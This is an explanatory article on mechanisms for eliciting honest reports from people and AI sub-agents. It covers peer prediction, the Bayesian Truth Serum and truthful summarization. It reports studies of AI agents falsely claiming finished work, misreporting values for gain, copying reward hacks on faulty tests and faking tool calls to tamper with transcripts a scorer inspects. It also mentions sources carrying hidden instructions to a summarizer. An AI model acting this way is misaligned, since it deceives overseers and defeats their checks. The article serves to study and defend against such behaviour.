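Miller and colleagues instead turn North's report into a forecast of East's report and pay North for the accuracy of that forecast. If North says "satisfied", the planner forecasts a 71 percent chance that East will say the same. If North says "dissatisfied", the planner forecasts 54 percent. Any strictly proper scoring rule will do. With the $1,000 Brier payment, and an honest East, North earns these amounts on average:

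| North's true impression | Says "satisfied" | Says "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | $795 | $764 |
| Dissatisfied | $720 | $751 |

North does best by telling the truth in both cases. It doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as it trusts the planner's figures and East's honesty.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is always saying "satisfied". If East says "satisfied" regardless of the supplier's actual service, North earns $917 by doing the same and $784 by saying "dissatisfied". Both teams earn more this way than the $780 they would each average by reporting honestly.

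It is hard to design a scoring scheme that avoids this problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two reporters who answer one question with two possible answers. In that setting, any scheme that asks only for their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that gives higher rewards than honesty.

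The planner also has to know how often good and poor suppliers satisfy their customers. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this from past ratings. If North has private reasons to disagree with the planner's estimate, it may misreport to correct the forecast.

North may also have other interests in the rating it gives. In the table, North earns only $31 more by being honest than by lying. If its staff would gain $5,000 from a good rating, perhaps because the supplier's salesman is a friend, the planner would have to multiply the payments by more than 160 to keep honesty more profitable. Miller and colleagues propose scaling up payments to outweigh conflicts of interest, but here a single opinion could cost nearly $150,000.

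### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

Later designs try not to rely on odds the planner knows in advance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two approaches: asking the reporters how answers are related, and having each reporter answer many similar questions.

Suppose North and East rate many suppliers. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule in 2013 that gives North one point if it agrees with East about the same supplier. It then takes a point away if North's rating of a second supplier matches East's rating of a third. The teams don't know which suppliers the planner will use for which comparison. With the same odds as before, the rule gives these scores:

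| What both teams do | Agreement on the same supplier | Agreement on different suppliers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 62.5% | 54.5% | 0.08 |
| Always say "satisfied" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Teams that always give the same answer now gain nothing from it. Two teams that reversed every answer would still earn 0.08, but they would have no reason to prefer this to answering honestly.

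The rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. If one team rates a supplier 4 out of 5, a colleague may be more likely to give either a 4 or a 5, and simple matching ignores this. Shnayder and colleagues found that peer grades from a large online course didn't meet the condition under which matching works. Their Correlated Agreement mechanism gives credit for any pair of answers that occurs together more often than it would by chance. Under this rule, no combination of strategies earns a higher score than honesty, and answering without looking earns a strictly lower one.

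*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that the planner must know which pairs of answers are positively related, though not how strongly. If it has reports on many tasks, it can estimate this from the reports themselves, but the guarantee is then slightly weaker. The tasks must also be alike, because ratings of a courier and a law firm, for example, may not be comparable enough for one to serve as the chance baseline for the other.

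### Predicting what others will say

The other approach is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. People also score higher for more accurate predictions.

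Suppose the planner asks a large sales force whether colleagues delay orders to protect their bonuses. Staff who have seen this happen expect 35 percent to say yes, and the rest expect 15 percent. Those who have seen it expect the average prediction for "yes" to be only about 20 percent, because most colleagues haven't seen it and will predict less. For them, "yes" has an expected score of about 0.55 and "no" about −0.17. For the rest, "yes" has an expected score of about −0.13 and "no" about 0.04. Both groups therefore expect to score higher by telling the truth, even though those who have seen delays know they are in the minority.

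The method depends on people treating their own experience as evidence about others. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) gives an example from Prelec. Someone who has had more than 20 recent sexual partners and lies about it will probably still give a higher estimate than other people of how common this is. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that schemes which ask for predictions will be widely adopted, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and the forms are cumbersome.

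The same comparison can also help choose an answer. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes. People who know better expect to be outnumbered, so "no" gets more votes than the group predicted. Choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted is called the *surprisingly popular* rule.

### A Truth Serum for language models

An AI planner could put these questions to a panel of language models. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, ICML workshop, 2026) tested several versions of the Truth Serum on 871 code-review items judged by four models. Every version was less accurate than a plain majority vote. The gap was only about one percentage point but statistically significant, and a smaller test on 150 general-knowledge and reasoning questions showed the same pattern. The Truth Serum did improve the match between confidence and accuracy,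 cutting the average calibration error by 21 to 32 percent.

Liu blames the models' shared training data, which makes them likely to err together. The method requires their errors to be independent given the right answer. Liu adds that models aren't strategic agents and that their stated confidence isn't a coherent belief.

Shared training may not be needed to explain the result, though. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, simulated four models with independent errors that were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time on two-choice questions. Majority voting got 85.1 percent right, and the surprisingly popular rule got 79.9 percent. The rule did worse because, under their formula for two options, it gives less weight to models that usually agree with the rest, and those are the most accurate models when errors are independent.

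Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the rule, so that models that agree more often count for more. The reversed rule got 90.5 percent right in the simulation. With four real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it got 90.0 percent, compared with 89.3 percent for majority voting and 91.0 percent for the best single model. It would be dangerous if some agents were copies, because three agents that run on one model and always agree would gain extra weight for agreeing.

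The two studies show that a planner shouldn't expect the Truth Serum to pick better answers from a panel of models. They didn't test whether it would keep models honest when they had a reason to lie, because the models in both studies had nothing to gain from a false answer.

### Letting a model read the reports

All of these schemes need short answers that the planner can count, but teams usually write paragraphs. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) proposes Language Model Mechanisms, in which reporters write freely and a language model reads everything, chooses the outcome and sets the payments.

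In the proposal's main example, a machine will work only if two plants use the same voltage. Six people each have one clue, three about the first plant and three about the second, and each clue is right two-thirds of the time. No single clue changes the odds that the voltages match, so nobody has a reason to bet in a prediction market. A model that reads all six reports can combine them. With these numbers, even a model that combined them perfectly would be right only about 62 percent of the time, although Della Penna says the group can determine the answer with high probability.

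If the planner eventually sees the outcome, everyone's payment falls as the model's forecast error rises. Otherwise, payment depends on how consistent the model rates the whole set of reports. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that the model can detect any single false report by comparing it with the others' true ones, and that informants care only about their payment, not the decision. Paying for consistency seems to bring back the problem of uniform answers, since six people who agree on a story in advance can be perfectly consistent.

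Schemes that give the model a narrower task have more evidence behind them. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, uses a model to estimate how well one written review predicts another review of the same item. This is Miller and colleagues' scheme with the language model supplying the probabilities. On reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by reviews by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. A second version gives credit only for what a review adds to the paper's abstract, and it penalized the machine-written reviews more heavily. A planner could use the same method to deny credit to teams that only restate the project summary.

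### Truthful Text Summarization

The most developed system of this kind pays reporters with attention instead of money. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, designed Truthful Text Summarization for search engines that merge several web pages into one answer. It works as follows:

1. The system splits the sources at random into two groups and drafts a summary of each group.
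2. It breaks each draft into single factual claims.
3. A language model reads each source and records whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The system judges a source only on claims from the other group's draft, so no source can choose its own test.
4. Each source earns credit for agreeing with other sources about the same claim, minus its rate of agreement across different claims, as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.
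5. The system drops every source that scores below a cutoff and writes a new summary from the rest.

Let π (pi) be the share of claims that are true. Let *s* be how much more often a source supports true claims than false ones, and *m* the average of the same figure for its peers. If every source takes a position on every claim, its expected score is

2π(1 − π) × *s* × *m*.

Suppose half the claims are true, the peers' average *s* is 0.6, and a careful source supports 90 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. The source's *s* is 0.7 and its expected score is 0.21. Its expected score falls to 0.168 if it reverses one position in ten, and to zero if it takes positions unrelated to the truth.

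Jiang and colleagues prove that, as the number of claims grows, no strategy does better for a source than careful, honest writing, and that careless writing does strictly worse. The guarantee is less useful for a summary of ordinary length. In one experiment, honest sources scored about 0.107 on average, and the cutoff was 0.06. By the paper's worst-case bound, a source with that average would need about 6,000 claims to be 95 percent sure of staying above the cutoff. The real risk of falling below it is probably much lower than the bound, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

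For each question in the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four faithful articles, one short but correct answer, one plausible falsehood, and one falsehood with hidden instructions to the summarizing model. A smaller model, Flash-Lite, then ran the system. The table shows how often the final summary answered the question correctly.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
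| Keep only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Jiang and colleagues also added four sources that contradicted every claim. A scoring rule based on majority agreement gave these sources about 0.94 and the honest ones negative scores, and its summaries were right 9.5 percent of the time. Truthful Text Summarization gave the four sources almost zero, and its summaries were right 74.2 percent of the time. But its scores for the honest sources averaged only about 0.03, and the researchers had lowered the cutoff from the usual 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. The usual cutoff would have removed most honest sources too, so a planner would have to adjust the cutoff to the quality of the whole pool.

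The results were weaker on real web pages. On 43 questions, accuracy rose from 46.3 percent with an ordinary summary to 65.9 percent with the system. On this small sample, the system was much better at catching hidden instructions than plausible lies. The source with hidden instructions had an average score of 0.021, while the deceptive source averaged 0.047, close to the lowest average for an honest source, 0.049.

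The proof also assumes that a source values being included just as much whatever its text claims. That might be true of a website that earns money from visitors, but it isn't true of North, which wants its project funded and gains little from appearing in a summary that describes the project as weak.

### When reporters share an error or an interest

Every scheme here treats agreement as evidence of truth, which makes sense only if the reporters have no other reason to agree. Three sales teams on the same commission plan have another reason, as do three AI agents built on the same model.

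Suppose all three teams want to keep a supplier and all call it satisfactory. If one team instead honestly says "dissatisfied", it earns about $130 less than the others under Miller and colleagues' scheme. If the planner has multiplied the payments by 160 to outweigh the teams' interests, that gap grows to about $21,000. The larger payments, which were meant to protect honesty, therefore increase the penalty for it when the other teams lie. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the honest team and the others all score zero, so their only incentive is their outside interest in keeping the supplier.

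Teams can score even higher by coordinating on something that varies between suppliers. Shnayder and colleagues cite work by Alice Gao and others on reporters who coordinate on an unintended signal. Suppose half of the suppliers send every team a holiday gift, regardless of how good their service is. If both teams praise only the suppliers that send gifts, they always agree about the same supplier and agree across different suppliers half the time, so they score 0.5. That is about six times the 0.08 they would score by reporting honestly. They may not need to discuss the plan, since everyone saw the gifts.

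Truthful Text Summarization has the same weakness. If most sources repeat the same falsehoods, *m* becomes negative. With an *m* of −0.3, the careful source from the earlier example expects a score of −0.105, and a source that reverses all its positions expects 0.105. The proof rules this case out by assuming that peers are informative on average, and the test with four uninformative sources didn't cover it. Jiang and colleagues accept that if ten sources say one thing and one says another, their method provides no basis for preferring the one. They suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation, which again requires a record of past accuracy.

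Shared errors make combined forecasts less accurate even when nobody wants to mislead. Suppose each AI agent's demand forecast is typically off by 100 units. If the errors are independent, the average of ten forecasts is typically off by about 32. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically off by about 74. Adding more such agents could not reduce this below about 71, the typical error from averaging just two independent forecasts. Peer scoring can make the problem worse by rewarding agents for repeating one another's mistakes.

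Some correlation is harmless to the rules that Ai and colleagues propose. Models tend to do well on the same easy questions and badly on the same hard ones, and the researchers prove that their reversed rule still has an advantage over majority voting in that case. But they assume that the models' errors on any single question are independent, and a false belief that several models learned from the same training data violates that assumption.

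A planner therefore needs information from outside the group. Gao and her colleagues recommend checking a random fraction of reports against the truth. When nobody can check the answer to the real question, the planner can mix in similar questions whose answers it already knows, provided the reporters can't tell which ones they are. With AI agents, the planner can also use these questions to measure how often two agents give the same wrong answer. If this happens much more often than chance would explain, the planner should count the two as one reporter.

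The planner can also add a reporter with a different interest. The accounts department, which handles the supplier's invoices and earns no commission, may know less about the service than the sales teams do, but its agreement with them is stronger evidence than a fourth sales team's. Using models from different companies is a weaker safeguard, because their training data overlap. If all the planner's agents share a base model, the planner will often learn more by having one of them open another customer record than by asking a tenth agent for its opinion.

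## Whether AI agents misreport when they gain from it

An AI sub-agent can send a false report for three different reasons. Suppose the planner asks North's agent to read 40 customer contracts and forecast how many customers will renew. The agent reports that it read all 40 and expects 36 renewals, but a careful reader would expect 28.

The agent may be *miscalibrated*, meaning it read everything but is too confident. It may have a *habit from training* of making work sound finished, so it claims to have read 40 contracts after opening 25. Or it may be *responding to a payoff*, because its prompt says a high forecast will get North more stock.

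To tell these apart, the planner can repeat the earlier test, giving copies of an agent the same data but different uses for the forecast, and also compare each copy's account of its work with a log of the files it opened.

| Cause | Forecast with nothing at stake | Forecast when high pays | Forecast when low pays | Contracts claimed / logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 36 | 36 | 36 | 40 / 40 |
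| Habit of overstating work | 36 | 36 | 36 | 40 / 25 |
| Response to a payoff | 28 | 36 | 20 | 40 / 40 |

A real agent may have all three problems, in which case its forecasts would start too high and also change with the stakes. Zhou and colleagues used part of this design, holding each agent's evidence fixed and changing only the payment.

### Agents that misjudge their own work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, though the difference was not always significant. Asking agents to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

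*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents overestimate their own scores on long, specialised tasks. Extra reasoning made almost no difference, and the smallest model was the most overconfident.

The planner can use the agent's record to correct this kind of error, as it can with a sincerely hopeful sales team. For example, it might treat a reported 77 percent as 22 percent.

### Claims of finished work

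A habit of overstating work is harder to correct, because the report doesn't show what the agent skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the agent's recorded actions. A file counted as covered if the agent saw a single line unique to it, yet 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs missed at least one file.

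The agents explicitly claimed that 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews were complete, did not mention the gap in 27.5 percent, and disclosed it in only 19.6 percent. Their prompts included instructions to say how they had scoped the review, and no pressure to hide anything.

Miscalibration explains this poorly. Each agent's context already contained the evidence of what it had read. False claims of completeness were roughly as common among agents that had seen under a tenth of the material as among those that had seen almost everything. If the agents had only lost track of a file or two, most false claims would have come from those that were almost finished.

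Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8 percent, but their users at least knew not to rely on the review.

In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to sub-agents. Requiring it produced more complete reviews but did not make the models more candid about gaps. Depending on the model, 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A planner that does this would repeat a sub-agent's overstatement as its own claim.

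The likely cause is training that rewards reports for looking complete, though Smyth and colleagues didn't test this. OpenAI blamed such rewards for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A planner shouldn't apply these rates to all agent work. The researchers developed the five jobs mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Models also differ a lot. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checked agents' claims of success against the state of the software they were using. On one set of personal-app tasks, agents that explicitly signal completion falsely claimed success in 75.8 percent of their failures. Within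 each set of tasks, the rate ranged from 13 to 89 percent across models, so a planner needs figures for the model it uses.

### When a false report pays

None of that shows that agents lie to gain something. The experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which 72 of 128 reports were false, comes closer to showing it. Two drone agents explore a grid whose squares are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. Each round, a coordinator tells the first drone what the target squares are worth, and the second drone knows only what the first one passes on. The second drone chooses a square, then the first chooses from the rest. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score and, subject to that, their own.

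In one round, the four squares were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. The first drone reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2. The second drone took the square worth 1, which left the 2 for the first. If the first drone had reported the true values, the second would presumably have taken the 2. The team scores 3 points either way, so the lie only moved a point from the second drone to the first. The first drone made the same kind of swap in all four rounds of that run and finished with 8 points to the second drone's 4.

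The setting therefore almost required the drone to lie, because an agent that follows its instructions exactly and has no separate rule about honesty should misreport. The 56 percent rate is weak evidence of how dishonest the model is in general, since swapping two of the four values every round already gives 50 percent. Every run also used the same payoffs, so there is no baseline for how many wrong values the drone would pass on when it had nothing to gain. Letting the first drone choose first would provide that baseline.

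In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) varied whether an agent could gain from a false report. They simulated a trading firm with a founder, a manager and two traders, all running on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each trader gets a private market signal that is right 70 percent of the time, decides whether to share it with the other trader, takes a position and reports that position to the manager. The manager never sees the true positions, but the simulator records them.

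In one version, the traders' budgets depend on their real results, so they gain nothing by misreporting. In the other, the manager divides a fixed amount of capital based on their reports. The founder's pressure on the manager ranges from indifference about which trader is ahead to a threat to cut the bottom trader's capital every round.

| | Budgets follow real results | Manager divides capital using reports |
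|---|---|---|
| False position reports | 23 of 1,200 | 4 of 1,200 |
| Signals withheld, no pressure | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Signals withheld, under pressure | 6.1% | 4.1% |

Misreporting was rarer where agents could have gained from it. That is mildly encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues are right to call the traders' results unresolved, because they never established that lying would have benefited the traders. Only three false reports came before a division of capital, and the traders who sent them lost slightly on average. The traders' standing instructions mention profit, budget and rank, but not that the manager relies on their reports. The study also used only one model, two traders and 12 simulated markets.

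Its main finding is that the manager split capital between the traders less evenly when the founder attached consequences to poor results. The average gap between their shares of the pot of 2.0 was 0.85 with such consequences and 0.55 without them, while explicit threats to cut capital appeared in 0.3 percent of the manager's messages, whatever the pressure. Excluding the pressure level with the largest gap reduces the difference from 0.30 to 0.18, and nobody checked the phrase lists against human readers. Still, a planner that supervises manager agents should check their allocations as well as their messages.

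*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found a clearer response to incentives. Agents ranked the partners they wanted, and a rule assigned the matches. The agents mostly told the truth under two strategyproof rules and misreported under two rules that reward some lies. Under one of the latter two, though, their lies often left them worse off. So an agent may lie when a rule rewards some lies but do it badly, and a planner can't assume that a false report reveals the agent's real interests.

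### Agents that learn from rewards

A stake can also shape an agent's reports through training, without any prompt. *Sharing is caring* (Wang, Wang and Sobey, 2026) simulates a factory that supplies a retailer and can send it the factory's true stock level, a random figure or nothing. The factory and the retailer are small neural networks that learn from rewards, not language models. The table shows what the factory earned when it had to follow one policy throughout, and how often it sent false figures when free to choose.

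| Demand | Silence | Truth | Random figure | False figures when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,696 | 1,693 | 1,711 | 41% |
| Low | 43 | 72 | −6 | 40% |

When demand was high, lying earned the factory 0.9 percent more than staying silent, a difference that may be noise. When demand was low, honesty was clearly best for the factory, but it sent false figures 40 percent of the time, close to the 33 percent that random choice would give. The agent seems not to have learned which option works. A planner that saw only the false reports could easily mistake them for strategy.

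Wang and colleagues say that honesty benefits both the factory and the retailer when demand is low, but the honest agents in their comparison were also penalized for each other's shortages, while the silent agents were not. When all agents were penalized this way, honesty raised the joint reward from 8 to 22 but cut the retailer's from 3 to −88. The factory's lies were random numbers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a factory that could choose which false figure to send might gain more.

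### When other reporters see a lie accepted

If one sub-agent's false report is accepted, others may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Passing this way works like a false report because it signals to the checker that the job was done properly. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

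Catching a cheat afterwards reduced copying but did not stop it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent.

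This is a reason for a planner to collect reports separately, and to remove a false report from shared records instead of just labelling it. After a false report has circulated, new agents are probably safer than the ones that read it. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, so we can only guess how far this applies to forecasts or budget requests.

### Assigned roles and real use

Agents in these tests may only be playing the role their prompts give them, and points in a game may mean nothing to a language model. The drone experiment is therefore weak evidence of a hidden motive. This should not reassure a planner much, because a firm that prompts an agent to win funding for North gives it a similar role, and a padded forecast wastes the same stock whether or not the agent wanted anything. The tests also provide little evidence about agents whose prompts give them no stake.

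In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real-world sessions between developers and coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and in 22.58 percent of these, the agent had described its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of problems fell. The count leaves out false reports that the developer didn't notice or didn't mention.

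*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 real work reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Of these, 37.24 percent contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3 percent overstated what the work had achieved.

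Many of these claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." A later agent that relied on this report would have wrongly assumed that the changes had been delivered.

Both studies are good evidence that deployed agents overstate their work. But neither varied what the agent stood to gain, so they can't show that agents distort reports to win resources for whoever they represent.

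The closest case to that is an incident Smyth and colleagues describe, citing the evaluation group METR. Agents trying to game a hacking benchmark expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, so they tested ways to tamper with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Comparing claims with logs, as described at the start of this section, therefore works only if the planner keeps the logs somewhere the agent can't write to.

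## Whether language models discount interested sources

A language model acting as a planner has to decide how much to believe a report from an interested source. The forecast-sharing test by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, couldn't distinguish a careful model from one that believes everything. To find out whether a model discounts interested sources, a researcher has to keep the report fixed and change what the source stands to gain.

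*Vigilance* means adjusting how much one believes a source according to its motives and competence. The idea comes from *Epistemic Vigilance*, in which Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from accidental and deliberate misinformation. Being vigilant about North's forecast means considering whether North knows its market (competence) and whether it would give the same forecast if it gained nothing from it (motives). Feeding a model false statements doesn't test the two kinds of vigilance separately, because a mistaken source and a lying one can send the same text.

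### What a rational listener would believe

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how much a rational listener should believe. In their model, a speaker chooses what to say by weighing the listener's payoff against its own:

combined payoff = λ × listener's payoff + (1 − λ) × speaker's payoff.

The weight λ (lambda) is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for a speaker who cares only about itself to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. The listener then infers from the recommendation how good the option probably is.

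Suppose North's manager recommends a new supplier. Beforehand, the planner thinks the new supplier is equally likely to be better or worse than the current one. If the firm switches, it gains 1 if the new supplier is better and loses 1 if it is worse. The supplier pays the manager either nothing or a $1,000 referral fee, which is worth 1 to the manager. Let *J* be the manager's combined payoff from a switch. In this simplified version of the model, the manager recommends the supplier with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4*J*)), which is 50 percent when *J* is zero and approaches 100 percent as *J* grows.

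Suppose a fairly selfish manager has a λ of 0.2. With no fee, *J* is 0.2 for a better supplier and −0.2 for a worse one, so the manager recommends better suppliers 69 percent of the time and worse ones 31 percent of the time. A recommendation then raises the planner's belief that the supplier is better from 50 to 69 percent. With the fee, *J* is 1 for a better supplier and 0.6 for a worse one, so the manager recommends 98 percent of better suppliers and 92 percent of worse ones. A recommendation should then raise the planner's belief to only 52 percent.

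| Manager's benevolence, λ | Belief after a recommendation, no fee | Belief after a recommendation, $1,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 92% |

The fee hardly matters if the manager cares mostly about the firm. The fee can even make the recommendation more credible. If the supplier pays the $1,000 only when it turns out to be the better supplier, the planner should give the selfish manager's recommendation a 76 percent chance of being right, compared with 69 percent without a fee.

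People reason in roughly this way. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), by the same three researchers, asked 626 people to judge credit cards, houses and medical treatments. The people recommending them ranged from strangers to close relations and earned different amounts for the recommendation. Average judgements correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. A simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence, fitted about as well.

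A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the full model from the crude rule by linking the adviser's payoff to the listener's. In one case, the card company split the bonus between the person recommending the card and the new customer. People then believed a recommendation more when the bonus was larger, as the full model predicts, whereas the crude rule predicts the opposite. So a planner instructed to always distrust anyone who gains from a decision would wrongly discount an adviser who profits if the project succeeds.

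The model is a good standard for how planners should treat one-off advice, but less so for a team that reports every quarter, because it assumes the speaker expects an ordinary, trusting listener. If North learns how the planner discounts its reports and exaggerates more to compensate, the planner again faces the cheap-talk problem described earlier.

### Advice compared with observed answers

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on whether language models meet this standard. The first adapted a study of people, Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, which found that competition encouraged dishonest advice and made other people's answers less influential.

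Two players looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more were blue. The second player had different, harder pictures with the same correct answers. After making a guess, the second player saw either the first player's advice or, secretly, the first player's actual answer, and could then revise the guess. A vigilant player should move less towards the advice, which the first player may have falsified, than towards the secretly observed answer.

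GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did so. They also changed their answers more when the players shared the rewards than when they competed, and were more sensitive to this difference than people were. But the models were told in the instructions that advice didn't have to be honest, so they didn't have to think of that possibility themselves.

Reasoning step by step made the models more trusting. People moved 34 percent of the way towards advice and 37 percent towards observed answers. When Wu and colleagues had the models reason before answering, the average shift exceeded 60 percent in three of four cases.

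### Recommendations with a known bonus

The second experiment used the credit cards, houses and medical treatments from the human study. For each, four people with different relationships to the listener made the same recommendation for four different payments. For a credit card, for example, the recommender was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and earned $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signed up.

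The language models rated the quality of each offer. In separate conversations, they rated how much each person cared about the listener and how much each payment would matter to that person. Wu and colleagues put the ratings from the separate conversations into the rational model and compared its predictions with the language models' ratings of the offers. The table shows the average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern.

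| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.326 | 0.643 |
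| Gemma 3-4B | 0.288 | 0.266 |

The large non-reasoning models did well, the smallest models did badly, and the three reasoning models fell in between or near the bottom. DeepSeek-R1's average combines a correlation of 0.793 when the model itself received the recommendation with one of −0.141 when it advised a user who had received it. In the second case, it took essentially no account of who was speaking or what they earned.

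Wu and colleagues' tests are too limited to show that reasoning makes models gullible. They limited the reasoning models to 750 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, which may have cut their reasoning short. They also ran each reasoning model 10 times per condition, compared with at least 40 for the others.

High correlations don't show that a model discounts by the right amount, either. Suppose a rational listener's rating falls from 80 to 60, 40 and 20 as the bonus rises, while a model's rating falls from 80 to 79, 78 and 77. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, but the model's barely change. A planner that discounted this little would still order almost everything North asked for.

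### Real advertisements

The experiment with known bonuses made vigilance easy, because the prompt gave the speaker's exact earnings. The third experiment used 300 randomly chosen sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. Wu and colleagues removed the brand names to keep the models from using prior information about the products, and gave them each message with the video's title and the channel's name and description. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B then rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

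The correlations with the rational model fell sharply, to between −0.011 and 0.190 across 12 combinations of language model and prompt. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the language model to consider why the channel was recommending the product and to pay attention to the channel's intentions and incentives. This raised the correlation in all 12 cases, significantly in eight, but the highest was only 0.312.

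Longer messages seem to distract the models. Even with the extra sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one condition was 0.386 for the shortest quarter of messages and about zero for the longest. A long project proposal may therefore be harder for a planner to discount than a one-line forecast from the same team.

This experiment measured whether each model's ratings were consistent with one another, so a model could do well while misjudging every product. Besides being more realistic, the task presented incentives differently from the earlier one. In the credit card example, bonuses ranged from nothing to $1,000, but every YouTube message was a paid advertisement and the prompt never stated the price. If a model assumed that most channels earned similar amounts, its ratings of the deals would vary little, which alone could lower the correlation. The collapse in correlation is good evidence that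 ratings stop following the rational model when the language models have to work out the incentives themselves, but it is weaker evidence that advertisements fool them.

All ten models are now several generations old. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), the closest newer test, found that six recent models could usually tell helpful suggestions from harmful ones when asked to value them, but often followed the harmful ones.

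### A kinder view of motives than people have

A planner that isn't told what North earns has to infer North's motives from what North writes. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that models attribute more charitable motives than people do. In their scenario, a doctor finds out that another doctor has been charging an insurer for treatment that patients never received. The first doctor then either reports the fraud or says nothing. The models rated four possible motives (duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague) on a six-point scale.

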